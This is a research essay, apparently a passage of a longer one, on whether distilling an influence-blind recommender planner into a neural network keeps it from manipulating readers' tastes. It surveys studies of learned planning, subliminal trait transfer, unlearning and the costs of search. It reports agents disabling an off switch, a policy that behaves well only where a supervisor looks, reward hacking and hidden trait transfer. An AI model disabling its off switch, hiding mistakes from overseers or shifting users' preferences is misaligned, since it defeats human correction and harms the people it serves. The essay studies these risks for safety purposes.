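Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks. The agents that ignored the supervisor earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are the most desirable because their cheating is obvious.

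Ignoring interventions can hurt as well as help. In two further tests, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored interventions, so they left their off switch alone but also drank whisky that made their later movements unreliable. The other two methods took interventions into account, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

None of these methods is a ready-made way to ignore influence on tastes. Q-learning takes account of changes in the situation, and a change in a reader's tastes is one of them. If Q-learning gave tomorrow's click full weight, it would learn to show B. The results support the narrower claim that a learning rule's assumptions determine what the resulting policy ignores. A developer who first imitates the blind planner and then trains on real outcomes has replaced one set of assumptions with another.

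*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the causal diagram to show that the agent can't see an intervention before it chooses. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that in a policy-gradient method, a step on which someone else's action fully replaces the network's own provides no learning signal. The network may therefore stay unreliable in the situations where people intervene most, and developers commonly add an imitation loss for those steps. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) instead trains the policy on whether an expert intervened, so that it learns to avoid interventions. This is useful if the policy avoids the mistakes that prompt them, but it could also learn to make its mistakes harder to notice.

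An intervention can also affect a network that has no incentive to respond to it. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose networks keep a running memory of the flight. While a supervisor steers, the memory keeps updating on manoeuvres that the network didn't choose. The drones were more likely to collide after the supervisor handed back control. The best of three redesigned memories reduced those collisions by 74%. A recommender with a memory could have a similar problem after an editor overrides some of its headlines, because it would be using a reading history that its own choices would not have produced.

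## What the copied network does in unfamiliar situations

A developer who never trains the student on real clicks still has to consider situations that the planner never labelled. For example, the site may try a new kind of story or attract a new group of readers, and the student has to pick a headline. The planner would search its cut model as usual. The student's choice depends on what it learned from the labels, and there are two quite different expectations of what it will do.

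### Two expectations

In 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge took the more reassuring view that amortized systems are likely to be much safer overall than direct optimizers. A direct optimizer, such as a tree search, takes the best action it finds, so with enough computing time it can behave in ways that have nothing in common with its past behaviour. An amortized system can only generalize from its training examples, so its behaviour should stay close to them. Extra computing power helps it match those examples better but doesn't let it search further. If the examples contain little that is dangerous, a more powerful network should therefore be safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, where the network gives dangerous actions more probability than the examples justify.

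Millidge was comparing learned policies with unrestricted search, whereas the blind planner never counts a change in a reader's tastes as a gain, however far it searches. If Millidge is right, the student is unlikely to produce something far outside its examples. It may still lose the planner's restriction, though, because showing headline B is an ordinary thing for a news site to do and would not be far outside those examples.

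The opposing view is that a network may learn to plan. On some problems, the best way to reproduce the right answers is to work out the consequences of each action, so training may produce a network that does this internally. Such a network would have its own world model in its weights, and a designer who deleted an arrow from the planner's diagram would not have changed that model.

Millidge accepted that this could happen but doubted that a powerful planner would fit inside the networks of the time. Those networks passed their input through a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no way to branch as a tree search does. He thought planning might develop more easily across several passes, as when a language model writes text and then reads it back. Critics replied that nobody really knows what architecture a planner needs.

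Suppose the site tries headline E, a quiz, a format it has never used. E draws a click today with probability 0.45 and shifts tastes enough that tomorrow's probability is 0.95. The blind planner scores E at 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and shows A. A student that relies on resemblance treats E like the most similar headline it knows. If E looks like a subscription offer, the student shows E, and if E looks like B, the student shows A. A student that plans with a complete world model scores E at 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 and shows it.

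Both student networks can make this mistake. The first makes it by accident, and its next mistake may have nothing to do with tastes, while the second will keep finding whichever new headline changes tastes most profitably.

### Look-ahead in a distilled chess network

The best-studied copy of a planner is a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines this network with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. It is a distilled planner because it learned from the results of searches guided by an earlier model, although those searches used the true rules of chess and had no missing paths.

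The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's move after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, interfering with its information about the third move should change its choice of first move.

Researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal activity for one square from the second run into the first. Copying the activity for the third move's destination square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

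The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection's strength to zero, one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Blocking the connections that trace what the piece could do after its third move had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles tested. A simple classifier given the network's internal activity predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when given an untrained network's activity.

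A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore do some planning. Jenner and colleagues looked only at difficult positions and followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak by then and varied widely with the type of position. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one of two lines, the network often chose the other, which is evidence that it considers more than one. This is still far short of searching through thousands of futures, so Millidge's doubt that a network can plan powerfully in a single pass has held up better than a doubt that it can plan at all would have.

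*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) is the most useful follow-up because it examines positions where the network gets the answer wrong. The researchers worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first partway through, but the last layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, repeated the earlier tests on them, and found that the look-ahead was working normally.

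The network seems to fail on the forgotten puzzles because it plays too cautiously. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Adjusting the network's internal activity to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of them. The same kind of adjustment raised its success on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it then failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

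Sandmann and colleagues then ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces the network's training labels. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the labels would have been right if these positions had been in the training data. The researchers think the positions most likely never were. This is the closest evidence I know of on how a distilled planner departs from its teacher in unfamiliar situations. In this case, the network falls back on what usually works, much as Millidge would expect.

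In the recommender example, the student could likewise show A to an unusual reader because A was usually the right choice in training. This is fine as long as the usual choice is harmless. But if most readers in the training data already liked B's kind of story, the planner would usually have chosen B, and the student would show B to suggestible readers for the same reason.

The steering result is less reassuring, because a small adjustment brought back answers that the network had computed but not used. A student network's blindness could come from a similar override, which a little further training might remove.

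### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error from rewards, without a planner to copy or a separate world model. The studies are therefore evidence about what training can build inside a network, but only indirect evidence about distillation. The agents are also recurrent, meaning they repeat their computation several times per step and keep a memory between steps, so they have the loops that Millidge thought a planner would need.

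*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found an internal plan that predicted one agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing a different plan into the network would change the agent's behaviour.

They first trained simple classifiers to read from the agent's memory, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Using the patterns the classifiers had learned, they altered the memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. An alteration succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.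 As a control, they made alterations of similar size using classifiers with random weights.

| What the false plan changed | Layer altered | Success with trained classifiers | Success with random classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
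| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

There were 200 levels of each type. The random controls varied widely between classifiers, so the weakest result, for boxes in the first layer, is not very reliable. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plan. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent forming plans in levels unlike its training levels, with extra boxes or with walls that appear partway through.

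In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a similar agent builds its plan. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of values covering the board, and 59 of them store the future paths of the agent or the boxes. Erasing what those 59 channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

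The connections between these channels extend a path square by square, and their weights encode how each move changes a position. These weights are part of a world model that training produced without anyone designing it. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and it could solve a 40 by 40 level only after researchers who understood the network multiplied these weights by 1.4.

### What learned planning implies about a missing path

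None of these experiments removed a causal path. The rules of chess and Sokoban applied in full during training, so the results can't show whether a student would restore a path that its teacher ignored. They do establish that a network can predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to choose what to do, which must be true if the opposing view is correct.

Whether such predictions would include influence depends on where the student learned its model. If the planner's labels cover many suggestible readers, the internal model that best reproduces those labels is also a cut one. If the labels cover few or no such readers, a complete model fits equally well, but the student would have to learn how B changes tastes from another source.

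A developer could easily supply that knowledge by accident. To save training time, they might start the student from the weights of the world model, which already predicts that B shifts tastes. They might also give the student a second task, such as predicting what readers do next, to help it learn useful features. If the student is a language model, it starts with knowledge of persuasion from its earlier training. In all three cases, training on the planner's labels shapes how the student chooses but doesn't remove what it has learned about influence.

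The developer could check this with the methods from the game studies, by finding the part of the student's internal activity that represents the reader's predicted tastes after B and altering it, as Bush and colleagues altered plans. If the student is blind, this should not change its choice, but altering the representation of the reader's present tastes should, because a blind planner does respond to those.

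Finding a prediction of future tastes inside the student would not prove that the student uses it, since Sandmann and colleagues found correct solutions inside a network that did not act on them. Failing to find one would not rule out that the student uses such a prediction, because the network might store it in a form the classifier can't read. Look-ahead in Leela depends heavily on the position, so the developer would need to run the check on readers whose tastes it would be advantageous to influence.

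### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language model may learn more from a label than the label contains, contrary to what I have assumed so far. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and trained a student, initially a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student often acquired the teacher's preference, although it had never seen the instruction or any mention of owls.

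van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers. The lists themselves give very little away. In the panda experiment, a simple classifier shown one list from each kind of teacher could tell which was which only about 53% of the time.

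The effect was uneven. Some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored. The effect was generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) blamed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save memory by training a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student's instructions. One student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf 97.9% of the time when its instructions called it ChatGPT, as they had in training. When they called it Qwen, the figure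 was 0.9%, below the 8.9% recorded before training. A developer who tests a student without the instructions used in training could therefore miss the trait.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this account. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA add-on and found that the smallest transferred the preference best. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalties that limit how far the weights can move and a larger number of distinct examples also strengthened the effect. Training all the weights could transfer the trait too, but only with far more data. LoRA is therefore one of several things that strengthen the effect, and a developer who keeps a student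 close to its starting point as a precaution may be making hidden transfer more likely.

Cloud and colleagues reported that teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. The teacher's instruction acts like a fixed push to the model's internal activity, and the student learns to reproduce that push, part of which is meaningful only inside that model. Traits that a direct push could not produce did not transfer, and transfer between different models was weaker. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between small models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures. Transfer also occurred when the students learned from feedback on their own outputs, and there, pairs sharing a base model had no consistent advantage. Using a different base model therefore gives some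 protection in many cases, but I wouldn't rely on it.

The transfer extends beyond one favourite animal. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, such as animals from the same group. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%.

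Most of this doesn't apply to a student that learns directly from a hand-written planner. The planner's code has no hidden preferences, and the headlines it chooses don't depend on its world model's predictions about tastes.

The risk arises if a developer distils the planner into one student and later uses that student's choices to train a smaller one. If the first student has begun to exploit suggestible readers, the tendency may pass to the second even if the developer deletes every example of B from the first student's records. If the first student is reliably blind, the same mechanism could help pass on its blindness. The analogy is loose in both cases, because a favourite animal is much simpler than a rule about which consequences to count. The counting skill is a somewhat closer match.

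### Suppressed knowledge and correct answers

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied a problem more like the planner's. Unlearning means training a model to stop showing some unwanted knowledge or skill. Usually this only suppresses the skill, and a little further training brings it back. The skill came back just as easily even when they trained a model that had it to imitate one that had never had it. But when a student with random starting weights learned from the outputs of an unlearned model, it copied the behaviour but not the suppressed skill. In its strongest form, a method they built on this result made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining needed.

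The blind planner resembles the unlearned model because its world model contains knowledge about influence that does not affect its choices. If the analogy holds, a student that starts from random weights should copy those choices without acquiring the knowledge, which would help preserve influence-blindness. The result for models that already had the skill points to a risk for students that begin as language models, since imitating a blind planner may change what they do without removing their knowledge of influence.

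Starting the student from random weights may delay the problem without preventing it once the developer trains on real outcomes. Relearning a whole skill takes work, but to exploit readers in the headline example, the student only has to learn that B raises tomorrow's clicks, and a few thousand real clicks could teach it that.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports that training on entirely correct labels can still increase reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. Azarbal and colleagues gave a model instructions that encouraged it to hack, kept only the responses in which it had not done so, and trained the model on those responses with the instructions removed. The trained model hacked more often than before. They found that the training responses contained more reasoning about the hack than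 usual, and concluded that training had reinforced this reasoning along with the answers.

This counts against the idea that blind choices are enough to produce a blind student, but only if the training data includes reasoning, which a headline label does not. Some developers add reasoning, as Molfetta and colleagues did when they turned game searches into written explanations for a language model. Suppose an explanation reads, "Headline B would make this reader fonder of our usual stories, but we choose A." The choice is right, but the student still gets practice in working out how to change someone's tastes. The developer can avoid this by writing explanations only from quantities in the cut model.

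### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that distils an influence-blind planner and tests whether the student is also influence-blind, though such an experiment would not be hard to run. The evidence above comes from unmodified planners, agents trained without a planner to copy, and language models with odd preferences.

This test needs simulated readers whose suggestibility the researchers know exactly, and two planners that differ only in the cut. As in the suggestibility test, let q be the probability of a click tomorrow after B. The two planners then disagree only when q exceeds 0.6.

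The researchers would vary the share of suggestible readers (those with q above 0.6) in the training data, perhaps using 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The 0% condition matters most because both planners make the same choices when there are no such readers. A student trained on those choices has no examples of how either planner treats a suggestible reader, so its behavior when it first encounters one comes from its own starting point and how it learns.

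They would also vary that starting point, using random weights, the world model's weights, and a pretrained language model's weights. On Millidge's argument, the students should mostly keep showing A. If learned planning is the greater danger, the students that start with knowledge of readers should switch to B as q rises, but those that start from random weights should not.

The point at which a student switches would also measure how much of the missing path it has restored. Suppose the student gives the change in tastes a weight w, where 0 means complete blindness and 1 means full use of its influence. It then scores B at

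0.4 + 0.5 + w(q − 0.5),

and prefers B to A once q exceeds 0.5 + 0.1/w. A student that switches at 0.6 has a weight of 1, and one that switches at 0.75 has a weight of 0.4. If w is below 0.2, the student never switches, because q can't exceed 1. To detect a weaker tendency, the researchers would need headlines whose scores in the cut model are closer together.

A second test would introduce new formats such as the quiz, including some that look like B but don't change tastes and some that look like A but do. A student that relies on resemblance would respond to the format, while a student with a restored path would respond to the change in tastes. The researchers could then alter the student's internal prediction of tastes to see whether its choice depends on that prediction. They could also train each student on real clicks and record how soon it begins to favour B for suggestible readers.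 This would test whether random starting weights give the kind of protection that Lee and colleagues found.

The three starting points and four sets of readers give 12 combinations. Results from a single run can mislead, so each combination would get 20 training runs, making 240 students. If each data set has 100,000 decisions and the planner uses 800 network evaluations per decision, labelling all four data sets takes 320 million evaluations. Training each student for 20 passes through its data takes about 6 million more, or 1.44 billion for all 240. The whole experiment would need less than twice the billion evaluations used to produce a single network in the break-even example, although the language-model students would need considerably more computation.

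Simulated readers are much simpler than real ones, so a student that stays blind with them might not stay blind on a working site. If a student restored the path even in this simple setting, that would be a clear reason not to let a copy act alone.

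## What it costs to refuse to distil

A developer who never lets a distilled copy act alone has to run the planner at every decision. The *cost of refusal* is the performance, money or time lost as a result, not counting the clicks lost to the blind rule itself.

### Three units of cost

Suppose the news site's planner evaluates a small network 800 times for each headline it picks. With roughly the same computation, a rival could run a network 800 times as large once. If the large network picks better headlines than the small network and the search together, the difference is what the site loses by refusing to distil, measured as *performance at equal compute*. If the large network picks worse ones, the site loses nothing by this measure.

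*Compute at equal performance* compares how much compute the planner and the network need to make equally good choices. *Response time* is how long the reader waits, and it matters mainly as a threshold. If the rest of the page takes 200 milliseconds to load, a planner that takes 150 is as good as a network that takes 2. A planner that takes five seconds is useless on that page, however little compute it uses.

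The planner uses many times more compute than the copy, but how much this matters depends on the price of an evaluation. If one cent buys a million evaluations, a site that makes ten million decisions a day pays about $29,000 a year for the planner or about $47 for the copy, a difference that a large site would hardly notice. If each evaluation is a one-cent call to a large language model, the planner costs $29 billion a year and nobody would run it.

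### Refusing to train a network at all

A developer could refuse to train any policy, or could train one to guide the search but not let it act on its own. Refusing to train any policy gives up far more, because it also makes the planner worse.

In the Hex experiment by Anthony and colleagues, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, a lead of about 604 Elo points. Doubling the simulations gave a 56% win rate, a lead of 42 points. At 42 points per doubling, the unguided search would need more than 14 doublings to catch up, or about 20,000 times as many simulations. Each guided simulation takes twice as long, so the unguided search would need roughly 10,000 times as much time. Nobody ran a search that long, and the gain per doubling probably changes as the search gets longer. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the unguided search would still need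 a hundred times as long.

A guiding policy seems even more useful when the world model is learned. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines MuZero, a DeepMind program that runs a tree search in a model it has learned. The model can become less accurate when it evaluates behaviour unlike the behaviour that produced its training data. The paper compares search guided by MuZero's policy with search that initially treated all actions alike, first in the learned model and then in a perfect one. Removing the guidance did more damage in the learned model in every task except the Atari game Breakout, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up for it. So the policy does more than save time, probably because it keeps the search among futures that the model can predict. I expect a cut model to need this help more than most, because it already contains mismatched combinations.

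A developer can preserve the cut and still use a network to guide the search, as long as the planner makes the final choice. The rest of the evidence therefore concerns the narrower refusal to let a network replace the search.

### What search added in Go and chess

Board-game programs from 2017 to 2024 provide the cleanest measurements, because researchers could run the same network with and without search. These systems are old, so the results show how much search can add to a network but don't show how well current networks play.

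The largest gap comes from AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. With five seconds of search per move on four of Google's AI chips, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. When the network played its highest-probability move without search, its rating was 3,055. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is not very reliable for ratings so far apart.

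Even without search, the network was a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics chips to beat the European champion in October 2015. Removing the search therefore undid roughly two years of progress.

For chess, the best comparison is by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. A network evaluates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead. They then held a tournament that included Stockfish and two programs that had learned by playing themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

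| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Difference | Network's expected score against the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 1.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 3.7% |
| Network trained on Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) | 412 | 8.5% |

The no-search ratings for AlphaZero and Leela are for their policy networks. Both ran 400 simulations per move when searching. The expected scores follow from the rating differences and count a draw as half a win. The Go and chess ratings are on separate scales.

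The Stockfish experiment comes closest to distilling a fixed planner, because a single unchanging program supplied all the labels. The copy reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, and it solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher. Against other programs, however, its rating was 412 points below the teacher's. That gap somewhat understates the difference in strength, because the teacher had to divide its time, about 1.5 seconds in total, equally among all the legal moves. When Stockfish could divide that time freely, its rating rose to 2,935, which is 636 points above the copy's.

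A larger network might close the gap, but progress was slowing. Networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters had ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. If each further doubling added 40 points, the copy would need about ten more doublings, or around a thousand times as many parameters, to match its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues already describe their networks as impractically slow. The labels also took 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. Stockfish could have chosen about 530 million moves in that time, so the copy would have to play at least that many before it saved any computation.

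The copy also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all lead to a certain win, the network gives them nearly the same score, and it keeps no record of the plan it was following. It could therefore switch between winning plans until the game ended in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish's move whenever the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so even their searchless player sometimes relied on the planner.

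In games like these, refusing to distil takes more computation but produces stronger play. That alone is enough for a developer who wants to win to keep the search running, so the pressure to replace it is weak.

### An exchange rate between training and search

A developer can also make up for a missing search by training the network for longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much more training this takes. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved copies of them throughout training, and varied the size of their search during play from 1 position to 512.

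On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the search about fifteenfold without losing strength, until the search covered only one position. This surprised him, because he had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute during play than during training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all of them.

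At this rate, replacing an 800-position search takes about 290 times as much training, although 800 is somewhat beyond the range he tested. This changes the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that the copy decides as well as the planner. If a network that matches the planner takes 290 billion evaluations to produce instead of one billion, the developer breaks even after about 370 million decisions instead of 1.25 million. A site that makes ten million decisions a day would reach that point in 37 days instead of three hours. Distillation can still save computation overall, but the developer needs a large and steady stream of decisions.

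The exchange rate also implies how a developer should divide a budget. Let T be the compute spent on training, s the search per decision and n the number of decisions. Since 15 is 10 to the power 1.18, equal performance requires

s = k · T^(−1.18),

where k is a constant that depends on how strong the player has to be. The total cost is T + n·s. Setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives

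n · s = T / 1.18,

so the cheapest plan spends about 54% of the budget on training and 46% on search, however many decisions there are. What changes is the amount of search per decision, which falls by a factor of about 3.5 whenever the number of decisions grows tenfold. If 800 positions per decision is the best choice today, a site with ten times the traffic should search 230, and one with a hundred times the traffic should search 66. The search doesn't shrink to a single position until traffic has grown more than 200,000-fold.

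Amortization pressure would mostly make the search shallower, long before anyone switches the planner off. This is a milder problem for a blind planner than outright replacement, because even a shallow search scores its actions in the cut model. But a shallow search relies more on its value network, and a value network trained on real clicks can bring back the missing influence.

Jones's rate comes from one game with very simple rules, and he said he wanted to see whether other games behave the same way. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that playing strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's results on training but not necessarily the exchange rate, and a news site's rate may be quite different.

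### Planning to learn and planning to act

A planner can improve a system by producing better training targets and by choosing better actions after training. A developer who distils the planner gives up only the second benefit. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020) trained versions of MuZero that planned at some stages and not at others, to see how much each benefit contributes. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated bodies, Sokoban and 9x9 Go.

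The study scaled scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full program got 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and chose its actions without search, had a median score of 46.7%. Computing the targets with a deeper search raised this to 68.5%. Using search only to choose actions while collecting training data instead gave 66.7%, because better actions led to more useful experience. The study concluded that planning helps most during learning. Continuing to search after training added little in most tasks. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Very deep planning was often unnecessary, and planning two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go.

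These results suggest that the pressure to distil will be strongest where search adds little after training. In those cases, a copy performs almost as well without the planner, and a developer who keeps the planner pays for computation that barely improves the results. I expect a headline recommender to be closer to most of these tasks than to Go, since it rarely has to look more than a few days ahead, though I know of no measurement of this.

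Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning with a good enough model made up for small differences from the training situations, but did not produce strong generalization by itself. So a developer who keeps the planner shouldn't expect much better performance with unfamiliar readers. The better reason to keep it is that its rule about tastes stays the same when the readers change.

### Planners that have to keep up with traffic

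Driving is a better guide to response time than board games, where a player can usually wait. In *PlanNetX*, Hoffmann, Fernandez Clausen and colleagues (2024) distilled a planner that controls a car's speed. At every step, the planner solves an optimization problem over the next 30 time steps. It favours comfort and progress while keeping a safe distance and observing the speed limit. Engineers wrote all these rules by hand, so the planner is fixed, although its model of the car is a set of equations rather than a learned network.

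They tested several copies in 1,540 simulated traffic scenarios. Each time below is the 95th percentile across the inputs they tried, and the last column gives the average distance between the copy's car and the planner's.

| Method | Time to the next control | Time to a whole plan | Distance from the planner's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 6.44 ms | 6.44 ms | – |
| Planner with a good starting guess | 5.08 ms | 5.08 ms | – |
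| Network that copies only the next control | 0.06 ms | – | 0.65 m |
| PlanNetX, which copies the whole plan | 0.10 ms | 2.62 ms | 0.24 m |
| PlanNetX with 90% pruning | 0.06 ms | 1.83 ms | 0.27 m |

PlanNetX produces the next control about 50 times faster than the quicker version of the planner, but it produces a whole plan only twice as fast. Either speedup may not help, because at 5 milliseconds per plan the planner can already make nearly 200 decisions a second, and a car that needs only ten a second gains nothing from more speed. The speedup matters when the onboard computer is weak or the car has to compare many candidate plans at once, the cases Hoffmann and colleagues have in mind.

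PlanNetX reproduced the planner's individual controls far less accurately than the simpler network did, yet its car stayed closer to the planner's path. It is reasonable to judge a copy of the planner by where the car ends up, but total clicks are a poor test of a blind recommender.

*RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) distils a diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a route by refining it repeatedly. The planner takes 100.91 milliseconds per route, and the distilled policy takes 12.41. On a standard test scored out of 100, the policy scored slightly higher than the planner when the other cars replayed recorded behaviour (89.98 to 89.19) and slightly lower when they reacted to its driving (81.86 to 82.93). On a harder set of scenarios with reacting cars, the policy scored 66.94 and the planner 69.22.

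The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the teacher was also a learned network and the copy also trained on a separate score for safety and comfort. Reddy and colleagues attribute the losses partly to that score, which gives progress less weight, and partly to the copy producing a single route where the teacher could sample several.

Reddy and colleagues also report results for PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules. It beat the distilled policy on five of the six main tests, including the standard one with reacting cars, where it scored 91.63. They point out that a car can do well on these tests mostly by staying in its lane. But PDM-Closed also won on a benchmark designed to be harder, 42 points to 27, even though the distilled policy was better at overtaking. In these simulations, at least, a developer who refused to use a learned policy would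 have given up very little performance.

### Language models that reason before answering

A language model can work through alternatives in writing before it answers, so it can do something like planning without a separate planner. A developer who wants search can either have an outside program run it and call the model to suggest or judge each step, or train the model to compare alternatives in its own text.

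Molfetta and colleagues took the second option when they distilled board-game searches into language models. They also ran Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on and off, which shows how distilled search compares with letting a model reason for longer.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average on mathematics tests | Unfamiliar games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reasoning off | 48.3 | 45.0% |
| Search distilled, reasoning off | 51.4 | 55.0% |
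| Original, reasoning on | 74.9 | 53.7% |
| Search distilled, reasoning on | 75.0 | 62.7% |

In the games, distilling the search helped about as much as switching on the reasoning. In mathematics, it closed only 3.1 points of a 26.6-point gap, partly because the model had trained on board games and that training had to transfer. Still, the result suggests that some of what a model gains by thinking at length is hard to distil into a quick answer. With so few runs and games, I wouldn't rely on the smaller differences.

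Distilling a search can also damage a model that already reasons well. When the reasoning version learned to reproduce the search explanations word for word, its win rate fell from 53.7% to 16.4%, and its share of legal moves fell from 100% to 31%.

Molfetta and colleagues also examined how closely language models' moves agree with a search. They had another model read each player's written reasoning to identify the chosen move, then ran a fresh 50-simulation search from the same position. Their own model won most often when the search both rated the chosen move highly and preferred it to the others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often won with moves that the search rated highly but did not prefer. Learned reasoning can therefore be about as effective as a search while choosing different moves, which is fine if the goal is to win games but not if it is to copy a blind planner.

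Developers now spend heavily on this kind of reasoning, which may weaken the pressure to distil, but only if each step of the planner's search takes little computation. A model that writes 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering runs its network about 4,000 times. A planner that evaluates the same network 800 times, with one pass each, needs a fifth as much computation, so a company that already pays for long reasoning has little reason to object to the planner's price. But the planner may need the model to reason at length at every step of the search, for example to predict how a reader will respond to an unusual story. Each decision then takes 800 × 4,000 = 3.2 million passes, 800 times as many as the model uses to reason once and answer.

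Even if the company can afford the planner, it may not want it. Most of the extra spending pays for reasoning by the network itself, which is still a learned policy, with no missing arrow that an engineer can check. I think heavy spending on answers reduces the pressure to make every decision in a single pass. It does much less to preserve a hand-written planner, because a reasoning model can also improve decisions without one.

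### Turning a cost into a delay

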